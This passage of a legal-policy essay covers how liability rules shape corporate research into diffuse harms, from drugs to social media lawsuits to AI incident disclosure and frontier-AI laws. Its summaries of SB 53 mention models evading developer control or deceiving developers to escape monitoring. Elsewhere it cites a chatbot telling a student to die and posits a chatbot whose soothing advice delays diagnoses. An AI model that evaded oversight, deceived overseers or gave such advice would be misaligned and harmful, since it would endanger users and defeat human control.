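The law professor Wendy Wagner made this argument before the rofecoxib case, in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). She explains that victims of a slow disease need research to prove general causation, and that the manufacturer is in the best position to do it. If the manufacturer does none, usually nobody else will, and the victims lose. If it does some and finds a risk, it has supplied evidence for their case. She calls these effects "immunity for ignorance" and a "penalty for knowledge".

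Wagner separates questions science cannot answer from questions nobody has paid to answer. For example, to show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, researchers would need to feed it to three million animals and keep another three million for comparison. Nobody can fairly blame a manufacturer for skipping that experiment. But courts treat this uncertainty the same way as uncertainty that an ordinary test could remove, and make victims bear the consequences of both.

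A company's incentive to investigate a slow harm depends on how likely outsiders are to discover it. Suppose a product has been on sale for some years, and its maker thinks there is a 20% chance that it causes a slow disease. If it does, past users could claim $500 million once somebody proves general causation, and future users could claim another $500 million. Outsiders have a 30% chance of proving it. Without a study, the company expects to pay 20% × 30% × $1 billion, or $60 million. If it runs a conclusive study and the product is harmful, it will have to pay past users, but it can stop selling in time to spare future ones. With the study, it therefore expects to pay 20% × $500 million, or $100 million, plus the cost of the study and any lost sales. The study would reduce the company's expected liability only if outsiders had more than a 50% chance of finding the harm.

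Before a product goes on sale, it has no past users, so a conclusive study can only reduce the company's liability. An inconclusive study is riskier, because if the company sells the product anyway and it later proves harmful, lawyers can tell the jury that the company had a warning. Some states protect manufacturers that did the best research available at the time, but Wagner points out that plaintiffs can usually sue in a state that does not.

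She exempts harms that appear immediately and diseases that point to a single substance, so her argument would not apply to thalidomide's birth defects. Her argument also raises a problem for proportional liability. Wagner notes that if nobody has tested the product, the court cannot estimate the probability that the company caused the harm, so proportional liability might make ignorance even more attractive.

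Her main evidence is a 1984 National Research Council survey, which found enough information for at least a partial assessment of health hazards for 92% of drugs, 94% of pesticides and 95% of food additives, but for only about 10% of unregulated chemicals. All these manufacturers could be sued under tort law, but only those selling drugs, pesticides and food additives also had to satisfy regulators. The gap suggests that a legal duty to test leads companies to do so when the threat of lawsuits does not. It does not show that fear of lawsuits stopped anyone from testing. Most chemical companies might have skipped tests even if nobody could sue, because tests cost money and buyers cannot easily check a company's claim that its product is safer.

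*When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2022) discusses companies that distort existing research as well as those that choose to remain ignorant. Wagner wants tort law to make companies investigate the widespread harms they may be causing. She builds on law professor Alexandra Lahav's "knowledge remedy", in which a court orders a company to study a hazard instead of paying compensation, and victims can use the results in later claims. In another essay, Wagner prefers such remedies to relaxing the requirement to prove causation, which she thinks could let too many unfounded claims succeed.

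### Duties to test

Drug companies cannot remain entirely ignorant of the harms their drugs cause. In 1962, Congress responded to thalidomide by allowing the FDA to demand proof that a drug is safe and effective before anyone sells it. Trials of a few thousand people will miss many common harms, so regulators also rely on reports of suspected side effects and on studies done after approval.

Reporting systems work best when an injury is unusual enough that a doctor will tell someone, such as a baby born without arms. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90% of serious reactions go unreported, and note that reporting systems are poor at detecting events that are already common, such as heart attacks. A doctor who treats an arthritis patient's heart attack has no particular reason to report the painkiller.

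Medical records can partly fill this gap. Moslemzadeh and colleagues searched the records of British patients who took rofecoxib and found 3,218 who had a first heart attack, stroke or case of heart failure. They checked whether these patients were more likely to be using the drug in the three months before the event than in earlier periods. This method would have produced a clear warning within two years of the drug's launch, about three years before Merck withdrew it. When they instead compared these patients with similar users who had no such event, the warning would have taken three years, and the estimated overall increase in risk was 18% instead of 83%.

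The two-year figure may be optimistic. Prescriptions for a new drug rise quickly, so anyone who falls ill is more likely to be taking it at that time than six months earlier, even if the drug is harmless. The researchers also knew which drug and illness to check, whereas a regulator watching thousands of combinations would get many false alarms. Still, if outsiders can find a common harm in a few years without the company's help, staying ignorant protects the company much less than it did in 1997.

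In 2007, partly in response to rofecoxib, Congress gave the FDA broader power to require safety studies of drugs already on sale. Companies often finish these studies late or not at all. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* covers several kinds of study that the agency can require after approval, including safety studies and tests in children. By September 2024, the FDA was satisfied that companies had completed 35% of the 316 studies it had required in fiscal year 2018. It had released companies from another 20%, for example because a study was no longer feasible. Another 24% were behind schedule, and most of the rest were still running, under review or not yet due to start.

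Companies are especially slow to finish required studies in children. Of 222 studies due by the end of 2024, they finished 24.3% by the original deadline, according to *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*. Ten years after a drug's approval, they had finished 59.5% of the studies, although the original schedules called for 92%.

According to the FDA, 25% of the studies required to investigate a serious safety risk and still open in September 2024 were behind schedule, compared with 41% of the open pediatric studies. If companies were delaying studies mainly to avoid bad news, the safety studies should be late more often than the pediatric ones. Trials in children are hard to recruit for, which may explain much of the difference. But many pediatric studies test whether a drug works and what dose to use, so companies are unlikely to delay them for fear of the results.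 The delays look more like neglect of work that brings in little money, though the totals could hide a few companies that are stalling on studies they have good reason to fear.

### Keeping pregnant women out of trials

In drug research, fear of traceable injuries also led people to a choice that made harm more diffuse. About 70% of pregnant women in the US take at least one prescription medicine, but most drug trials exclude them. Researchers and companies often say they fear lawsuits if a child is born with an injury. The National Academies' *Advancing Clinical Research with Pregnant and Lactating Populations* (2024) examined that fear at the request of Congress.

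The committee found no reported case since 1962 in which anyone sought damages for an injury from a pregnant woman's participation in a trial. It found more than 1,000 cases over drugs that pregnant women took after approval. Most were against companies that made or sold the drug, and most alleged an injury to the fetus. The committee also found some evidence that companies could have avoided part of this liability by including pregnant women in their trials.

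Excluding pregnant women from trials does not stop them from taking the drug later. Suppose a drug raises the rate of a birth defect from 3% to 4%, and 100,000 pregnant women a year take it once it is on sale. By the formula, a trial would need about 5,400 women in each group, and the drug would harm 54 children in the treated group. Without the trial, it would harm 1,000 children every year until somebody noticed. But the 54 cases would occur in a trial with a named sponsor, signed consent forms and careful records, while the 1,000 would be scattered among 3,000 children who would have had the same defect anyway. Margaret Foster Riley, who chaired the committee, told Healio (2024) that pregnant women join "a vast, uncontrolled study" whenever they have to use a drug.

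The committee notes that manufacturers sued over such an injury may argue that they did not know of the risk and had no duty to find out, since the FDA did not require trials in pregnant women. This is the reward for ignorance that Wagner describes. But the 1,000 cases suggest that ignorance does not reliably protect companies, and that they may have misjudged which choice was safer for them. They seem to have reacted to how easily an injury could be traced to a trial, without adding up the claims that might follow from untested use.

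The committee acknowledges that the count of lawsuits is limited as evidence, because few trials included pregnant women and there were therefore few opportunities to sue over one. Liability was only one of several reasons for leaving them out. Trials in pregnancy are expensive, few researchers have experience with them, and companies can sell a drug to all adults without them. From 1977 to 1993, the FDA advised companies to keep most women who could become pregnant out of early trials. Many people also remember thalidomide as a reason to protect pregnant women from research, although the disaster happened because nobody had tested the drug properly before selling it to them.

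### Products that need no trial

Most AI products are more like the unregulated chemicals in Wagner's comparison than like drugs. A company can usually release a general-purpose chatbot without a trial of its long-term effects on users, so it has no equivalent of VIGOR or APPROVe that might uncover a slow harm by accident. AI companies do compare versions of their products on large numbers of users, but a test that records only how often people return to a chatbot cannot detect a delayed diagnosis. Merck's trials detected heart attacks because the researchers recorded each patient's health.

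Trial size would be less of an obstacle for chatbots than it is for drugs. In the medical chatbot example, the soothing version raises the death rate among seriously ill users from 10% to 11%. The formula calls for about 15,000 seriously ill people in each group. Only one user in a thousand is seriously ill, so each group needs about 15 million users. No drug company could recruit that many people, but a chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users could assign them to two versions at little cost. It would then need users' consent and access to medical records to find out who died.

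Moslemzadeh and colleagues could study rofecoxib because British doctors record prescriptions and heart attacks in the same file. But no doctor routinely records which chatbot a patient consulted or which version of the model gave the advice. Outsiders are therefore less likely to discover a slow harm from a chatbot than one from a drug like rofecoxib, and by Wagner's reasoning the chatbot's maker has more to gain from not looking.

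## Recommender systems: whether population-wide harm reaches the company in the end

The social media lawsuits are the closest thing yet to a test of whether a company pays for harm spread across a whole population. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube all rely on recommender systems, software that chooses what each user sees next. Critics blame these systems for depression, lost sleep and eating disorders among teenagers, all of which were common before social media existed. On the exposure view, the companies should have expected to pay for any increase in these problems and designed their products accordingly. In March 2026, two US juries found against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and one also found against Google, which owns YouTube.

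### How engagement ranking works

A ranked feed starts with a large pool of posts. For each post, the system predicts how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, share it or keep watching. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the results and shows the highest-scoring posts first. Twitter, now X, published its main weights in 2023, with 0.5 points for a like and 13.5 for a reply. If a user has a 10% chance of liking a photo of a friend's dog and a 1% chance of replying to it, the photo scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5, or about 0.19. If the same user has a 4% chance of liking an insulting post about politics and a 3% chance of replying, that post scores about 0.43 and appears first, even if nobody at the company wants to make users angry.

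Companies could choose other goals. *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, 2026) describes testimony by Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms, that Meta could optimize for education or well-being, or ask users more often what they value. He had also found that Meta commonly judged changes by very short experiments. The neglect view predicts this pattern, because such an experiment can show that teenagers spent more time on the app that week but not that they were sleeping worse months later.

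Any resulting harm would be visible in rates across a population but hard to trace in individual cases. A depressed teenager may have many reasons to be depressed and probably uses several apps. Even a complete record of what she watched would rarely contain one post that by itself made her ill.

### What experiments have found

Researchers have good evidence that engagement ranking changes what people see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts Twitter's algorithm picked for 806 users with the posts they would have seen in chronological order. Among political posts, 62% of the algorithm's picks expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% were hostile to the other side, compared with 38%. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked.

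The effects on users themselves are smaller and less consistent. *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. Moving hostile partisan posts up or down changed how warmly people felt toward the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned almost 5,000 US users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the ranked feed used X more and moved toward conservative positions on some issues, but those who switched away from it did not move back, apparently because they kept following accounts the algorithm had shown them. Neither switch changed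 how people felt about the opposing party.

That asymmetry may help explain an earlier null result. Around the 2020 election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the apps, but the study found no significant effect on polarization or political knowledge. Other researchers later pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed its standard algorithm to reduce misinformation around the election, so the comparison may have understated the algorithm's usual effect.

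None of these experiments studied children or set out to measure mental illness. The best large experiments on mental health had people stop using an app altogether. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) asked tens of thousands of adults to deactivate Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election. People who left Instagram for six weeks scored 0.041 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for one week. The effect seemed to come mainly from women under 25. For Facebook, the improvement was 0.060 standard deviations, mainly among people over 35.

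An effect of 0.041 is too small for most users to notice. If scores follow a bell curve, Instagram shifts everyone by that amount, and 10% of users fall below some threshold for serious distress, then about 9.3% would fall below it without Instagram. The relative risk is only about 1.08, and there is a 7% chance that the app caused a given distressed user's distress. Among ten million users, the difference is still 70,000 people.

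### What Meta's researchers knew

Meta studied its own products far more than Wagner's account of deliberate ignorance suggests. The New Mexico court cites an internal report from 2018 that called autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications "addictive-like". A presentation from May 2020 described teenagers' brains as about 80% mature and linked fewer notifications to less time spent on the app. In August 2022, another presentation estimated that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed signs of problematic use, and that 7.4% used it when most people would be asleep. The public knew little about Meta's internal research until *The Wall Street Journal* published leaked documents in 2021.

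Court filings reported by Reuters in November 2025 describe a 2020 project by Meta and the survey firm Nielsen, in which people who gave up Facebook for a week said they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta did not publish the result and reportedly stopped the project early. The company says it stopped because the method was flawed. That objection has some merit, since people who expect to feel better without Facebook may say that they do.

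In October 2025, a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that the District could use messages in which Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about teenagers. Such messages are normally confidential, but the judge applied an exception for legal advice that furthers a crime or fraud. Meta said the messages were ordinary conversations between lawyers and a client, and that nobody had deleted any findings. A month earlier, current and former employees had told Congress that lawyers screened research on children who used Meta's virtual reality headsets. Meta denied suppressing that work and said it had approved nearly 180 studies of social issues in virtual reality since 2022. The federal judge in the states' case against Meta also raised concerns about how the company was handling attorney-client privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social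 Media Harms*.

Here the worry about liability is explicit, whereas the slide from Merck's executive meeting mentioned marketing. This is good evidence for a narrow version of the steering view, in which the threat of lawsuits affects what a company records. It is not evidence that Meta chose infinite scrolling because its harms would be hard to trace, since the company had an obvious commercial reason to want people to keep scrolling.

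### The Los Angeles verdict

The first lawsuit by an individual user to reach a verdict concerned a 20-year-old woman whom the court identified as K.G.M., or Kaley. According to her lawsuit, she got hooked on the apps in childhood, and they made her existing psychological troubles worse. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube as defendants.

Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act protects internet companies from liability for what other people post, so her lawyers sued over design instead. The companies built infinite scrolling and autoplay themselves, and these features keep people watching whether the videos show makeup or football. During the five-week trial, the companies repeatedly objected that the evidence was straying into content. Design and content are hard to separate, because a feature that keeps a girl watching does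 her more damage if the videos are about starving herself. Ranking is even harder to classify, because its purpose is to select other people's posts. YouTube also argued that it is a video service, not a social media platform, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

On March 25, the jury found that both companies had been negligent and that their negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming her, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). In California, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. Jurors had to find it more likely than not that the negligence met this standard, but they did not have to find that social media mattered more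 than everything else in her life combined. The standard suits a claim that a product made existing troubles worse, and it lets a jury weigh one person's history instead of applying an average from a study.

The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta and Google asked the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and she refused in early June. Meta filed a notice of appeal on July 7, and YouTube followed on July 13. Meta says that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Meta's appeal was still pending in early November, so the best-known verdict holding a company liable for this kind of harm could still be overturned.

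### New Mexico's claim on behalf of the public

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $375 million. The state had sued under its Unfair Practices Act, which penalizes companies for misleading consumers, so it had to show that Meta misled young users but not that any one of them had fallen ill. The judge told jurors to count people under 18 who used Meta's platforms because nobody had properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had known. The jury found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each. KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026) reports that the count covered 37,500 users, a quarter of the state's teenagers, which works out at two violations each.

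A judge heard the second half of the case, which dealt with the harm itself, without a jury. New Mexico argued that Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to everyone, as when someone fouls the air or pollutes a river. Meta's lawyers compared the company to a polluting factory, arguing that a court may stop the pollution but may not close the factory. Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid accepted the comparison and held that the pollution was the psychological harm to children and their sexual exploitation, which burdened schools, hospitals and the police.

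To estimate the psychological harm, the state relied on Zachary Ward, an expert in health science, who analyzed a 2023 survey of the state's students. He attributed 26% of the cases of depressive symptoms among young people to social media, along with 20% of the cases of anxiety and, in middle schools, 40% of the disordered eating. These shares are all below one half, so in a court that applied the threshold rule strictly, an average teenager with one of these problems would lose if she relied on the state's figures alone. The figures also cover social media as a whole rather than a single platform, and half of US teenagers use Instagram daily while 73% use YouTube daily. A very heavy user might have a stronger claim, but she would need evidence about herself.

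The state had to prove only general causation and that Meta had contributed substantially. Judge Biedscheid held that other companies' contributions did not excuse Meta, citing a California decision against several makers of lead paint. Under his ruling, Meta could not escape liability in the way Shavell described for two companies whose accidents look alike. He also wrote that even without Ward's percentages, more anxiety, depression and lost sleep were the "highly probable result" of how Meta pursued engagement.

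In August, the judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, of which $420 million will pay for treatment (Michigan Public, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, 2026). He also ordered other measures for five years, including monthly limits on teenagers' use and restrictions on notifications (FOX Business, *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M*). But as Hendrix (2026) explains in *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*, the judge would not make Meta remove infinite scrolling or autoplay. He thought that removing them might put Meta at an unreasonable disadvantage to its competitors and conflict with free speech and Section 230, and he left such industry-wide features to legislators. Meta said it would appeal.

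### The dispute over the science

Many researchers doubt that the evidence supports these findings. The National Academies' *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024) concluded that existing studies did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Ferguson (2024) combined 27 experiments and found an average effect on mental health too small to distinguish from zero. Orben and Przybylski (2019) used surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being.

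Surveys like the one New Mexico used also make it hard to tell whether social media causes harm. Students who went on social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression than students who used it less, but unhappy teenagers may simply spend more time on their phones. Ward adjusted for the other influences the survey recorded, but could not adjust for those it missed. Three of Meta's experts testified that studies do not definitively establish that social media harms mental health, and a fourth criticized Ward's calculations. Biedscheid rejected the experts' approach as too restrictive and preferred to consider surveys, experiments and doctors' experience together.

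The experiments that find little effect also have limits. Most are short, most involve adults, and in nearly all of them one person gives up an app while their friends stay on it. If Instagram harms a school by changing how everyone there behaves, a student who quits alone is still exposed to that harm. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) avoided this problem by using the dates on which Facebook opened to different US colleges between 2004 and 2006. Students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived. But Facebook in those years had no feed ranked by predicted engagement, so something else about it, such as constant comparison with other students, must have caused the harm.

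It is fairly likely that social media does some harm to some young people. The evidence is weakest on the question that matters most for design, which is how much of that harm would go away if a company stopped ranking by engagement and changed nothing else. No good experiment has answered it, though the companies could run one at any time.

### The settlements

Since March, companies have mostly paid to avoid another verdict. A small Kentucky school district's case was due to be the first of about 1,200 similar cases to go to trial, according to Fortune (2026). Legal Examiner reports that the district settled for $27 million, with Meta agreeing to pay $9 million, Snap and TikTok $8 million each, and Google a little over $2 million. In July, a Florida teenager settled with TikTok, YouTube and Snap and then dropped the claim against Meta.

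The largest agreement came in August, in the second week of a federal trial in which several states were suing Meta. Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other major platforms adopt comparable protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, add that YouTube and TikTok would also have to pay a matching sum between them. The judge approved the deal the day the states announced it.

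Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, reports that TikTok agreed in September to pay Alabama at least $100 million, and that all four companies settled with two more teenagers shortly before or during their trial in the fall. More than 3,000 cases remain in the California state proceeding and more than 3,000 in the federal one. Judges choose a few as test cases so both sides can learn what juries think the rest are worth. The law professor Eric Goldman told Bansal that settling the test cases defeats this purpose. Another law professor, Gregory Dickinson, thinks the companies have decent defenses on causation, because a plaintiff can rarely show that a specific feature harmed her. He says they are settling cases they might win because they want to avoid the risk of a massive verdict.

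This favors the exposure view more than the formal rules of causation suggest. An argument that would persuade an epidemiologist may not persuade twelve jurors who have read the company's emails, and a company facing thousands of trials has to allow for that. But a company that settles does not admit liability or set a precedent. Settling can also keep internal documents out of a public trial, and Sarah Gardner, a campaigner and longtime critic of Snap, believes Snap settled for that reason.

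### Whether the bill is large enough

Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, or about $550 million a day.

| Payment | Amount | Time Meta takes to bring in that much revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict, shared with Google | $6 million | 16 minutes |
| Meta's share of the Kentucky settlement | $9 million | 24 minutes |
| New Mexico, penalty and fund together | $942 million | less than 2 days |
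| Settlement with the states, minimum | $12.1 billion | 22 days |
| Settlement with the states, maximum | $17.1 billion | 31 days |

The first large award did not worry investors. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that New Mexico's $375 million was less than a fifth of what the state had sought, and that Meta's shares rose 5% in early after-hours trading.

Comparing the amount with Meta's total revenue is misleading, though, because most of that revenue comes from adults. An average of 180,116 New Mexico teenagers used Instagram each month between 2018 and 2024, so $942 million comes to about $750 per teenager for each of those seven years. Meta's average revenue per Facebook user in the US and Canada was a little over $200 in 2023. If Meta had expected to pay at New Mexico's rate everywhere, it would have had a strong reason to redesign its products for teenagers or turn them away.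 New Mexico has about 0.6% of the US population, so the same rate nationwide would come to roughly $150 billion. Meta settled with most of the other states for around a tenth of that.

Like the charges under New York's climate law, the payments depend very little on what the company does next. The design changes come from the other terms of the deal. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), from the California Attorney General's office, describes a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block between midnight and 6 a.m., no notifications during school hours and no display of like counts. Only a parent can lift the time limit and the night block. Teenagers will also be able to choose a feed that is not personalized, but the announcement mentions no ban on infinite scrolling or ranking by engagement. An independent auditor will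 check compliance.

Competition explains some of the caution. If Meta alone makes its apps less absorbing, teenagers can move to TikTok and be harmed there instead. Under the deal, the daily limit would fall from two hours to one if rivals accept similar terms, and Meta has agreed to pay billions more in that case. This suggests that Meta would rather bear a higher cost alongside its competitors than a lower one alone.

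### Whether it came soon enough

Meta's researchers described some of its features as addictive-like in 2018, the press published the leaked documents in 2021, and most states sued in October 2023. The first verdicts came in March 2026, about eight years after the internal warning and four and a half years after the press reports. Merck's settlement over rofecoxib came about seven years after the VIGOR trial. Both were fast compared with asbestos, but a child who was 13 in 2018 was no longer a teenager when a jury first heard the evidence.

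After 2021, and before any verdict, Meta added separate accounts for teenagers, with stricter settings for privacy and messages. Some former employees and child safety experts call these features window dressing. The exposure view predicts that a company expecting liability will make changes before the harm becomes public. Meta's changes followed publicity and grew as the lawsuits did, so the threat of liability seems to have affected design mainly once outsiders could point to the harm.

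European regulators have tried to act earlier. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, so the European Commission can penalize a design without tracing an illness to it. The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, which for Meta in 2025 would be about $12 billion, close to the minimum it will pay the states over ten years. The Commission opened an investigation of TikTok in February 2024 and one of Facebook and Instagram that May, both partly about addictive design. In February 2026, it reached the preliminary view that TikTok had broken the law. It said TikTok had not properly assessed how infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and its recommender system affect users' well-being, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use such as the time children spend on the app at night. TikTok called this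 account false and without merit.

The Commission moved much faster over TikTok Lite, a version of the app that rewarded people in France and Spain for watching videos. It opened proceedings in April 2024, TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and by August the company had made a binding promise not to bring them back. But TikTok gave up very little by dropping a new feature in two countries, whereas infinite scrolling and personalized ranking are central to its main product.

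## Which AI harms companies disclose and laws count

The social media settlements show what companies eventually paid for a widespread harm, but under the exposure view, the companies must also have expected to pay. Outsiders can rarely observe what a company expects, but securities filings offer some evidence. A company with shares on a US exchange must describe its material risks to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and a company can face lawsuits for misleading statements about it. If a company's lawyers expect some kind of AI harm to bring large fines, lawsuits or lost sales, they have good reason to mention it.

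### AI incidents and securities filings

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared these filings with harms that AI systems had caused. They collected 9,001 incidents between 2016 and September 2026 from three public databases, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or used the systems involved. A language model sorted the incidents, and the passages about AI in the filings, into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security flaws. Its labels closely matched a human's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers could check whether the company had named that type of risk before the incident and whether it did so in its next filing.

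In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's owner, Alphabet, had already disclosed that type of risk to investors. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, which threatened their income and press freedom. Alphabet did not disclose that type of risk before or after the incident.

Companies named the type of risk for about half of all the incidents. They named it for 67% of system failures, in which a system makes errors, proves unreliable or comes under attack, but for 2% of "social system harms", which damage the supply of reliable information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. They left it out for 78% of incidents that harmed society as a whole, compared with 41% of those that harmed individuals or organizations.

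| Kind of harm | Undisclosed in earlier incidents | Undisclosed in recent incidents |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | 61% (2016–2019) | 19% (2024–2026) |
| Representational harms, such as demeaning or biased portrayals of a social group | 85% (before 2024) | 3% (since 2024) |
| Social system harms | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since 2024) |

A company that lists many risks will match some incidents by chance. To measure this effect, the researchers randomly swapped the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year, and repeated this 1,000 times. Companies had named 62% of system failures in advance, compared with an average of 54% in the shuffled data. They had named 1% of social system harms in advance, compared with 29% in the shuffled data.

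The gap also appears within individual companies. Alphabet had named the risk type in advance for 66% of its system failures and none of its social system harms. The figures were 60% and 0% for Microsoft, and 61% and 4% for Meta. Across the 13 companies with both kinds of incident, the gap was 52 percentage points, close to the 61 points for the whole sample.

The size of the gap depends partly on how broad the risk categories are. When the researchers used seven broad categories instead of 24, the undisclosed share of social system harms fell from 98% to 58%, while the share for system failures stayed at 33%. But with such broad categories, a warning that a chatbot may give wrong answers would count as a warning about damage to the news media.

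### What the filings reveal about expected costs

Allmendinger and colleagues think companies disclose a harm mainly when somebody can hold them responsible for it. Someone who suffers discrimination or a privacy violation can complain or sue, whereas nobody has an obvious claim for a general decline in reliable news. Even when companies disclosed a risk, they often described it as a risk to themselves. For 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents involving unsafe or faulty AI systems, the company named only itself as a possible victim in the relevant passages.

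This counts against the exposure view, at least for harms to society. If Alphabet expected to pay for such harms, it should have named them to investors about as often as it named system failures. However, the researchers observed disclosures but not costs, so they cannot rule out that companies expected a cost and failed to report it.

The filings are weaker evidence about what companies learn from their own failures. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, companies in many industries began to name AI risks at about the same time. The share that named any AI harm rose from 13% at the end of 2022 to 57% in the third quarter of 2026. Only 6% of companies' first mentions of a type of risk came within a year of their own incident of that type. Representational harms may therefore have entered the filings because lawyers across industries were adding similar warnings. New European rules in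 the same period are another possible explanation, and the study cannot separate the two.

The warnings can be very general. Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as a warning for an incident in which its Bing chatbot made things up. A company may also leave out a harm because it is small relative to its business. Amazon had named the relevant risk type before only 8 of its 150 incidents and Apple before 12 of 72, although many of these incidents were easy to trace.

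OpenAI, Anthropic, TikTok and X are missing from the study because they do not file these reports. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. The filings also cannot show how a company designs its products, because it might work hard to reduce a harm that it never mentions to investors.

Social system harms are also only one kind of diffuse harm. The medical chatbot's delays injure individuals, and the researchers would probably have classed them as overreliance or unsafe use. The undisclosed share for the group of five risk types that includes this category was 76% before 2024 and has been 30% since. But the deaths would probably never have entered the study, because the databases depend on press coverage.

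### How the laws define a reportable harm

California's SB 53 was the first US state law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk" and follow it.

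The definition, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, has two parts. The model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". In that incident, the model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
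- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include harm that meets the definition of catastrophic risk, and even a single death or injury if it results from a loss of control of the model or from someone stealing or tampering with its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring if this materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt.

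New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally set a different threshold from California's. The version signed in December 2025 covered harms involving at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Amendments signed in March 2026 aligned the law with California's. They take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the requirement that the harm come from a single incident.

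New York gives developers less time to report an incident, 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe it has occurred. But the law does not let injured people sue over violations, and it preserves a developer's right to argue that another person, company or "factor" was responsible for the harm. A developer could use that argument whenever a harm has several possible causes.

The EU AI Act sets a much lower threshold for a "serious incident". An incident or malfunction counts if it directly or indirectly leads to one person's death or serious harm to someone's health. Serious damage to property or the environment also counts, as do some disruptions of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. Companies that provide high-risk systems must report these incidents to regulators, though not to the public, once they establish a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood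 of one, between the system and the harm.

The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk". This can include foreseeable negative effects on public health or society as a whole that can spread widely, even if no particular event causes them. But the risk must be specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities", so it may not include harms that a much weaker model could also cause, such as reassuring people too much. Another part of the Act bans certain manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, and the Act's preamble recognizes that such harm can accumulate over time.

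### A harm that kills 500 people a year

Suppose the medical chatbot runs on one of the most advanced models and causes 500 deaths a year, one at a time. In one version of the example, it tells each victim to take a fatal dose of a painkiller. In the other, its soothing manner leads seriously ill users to put off seeing a doctor, and 5,500 of them die each year instead of 5,000.

| Rule | 500 fatal overdoses | 500 extra deaths from delayed diagnosis |
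|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Does not count them | Does not count them |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Does not count them | Does not count them |
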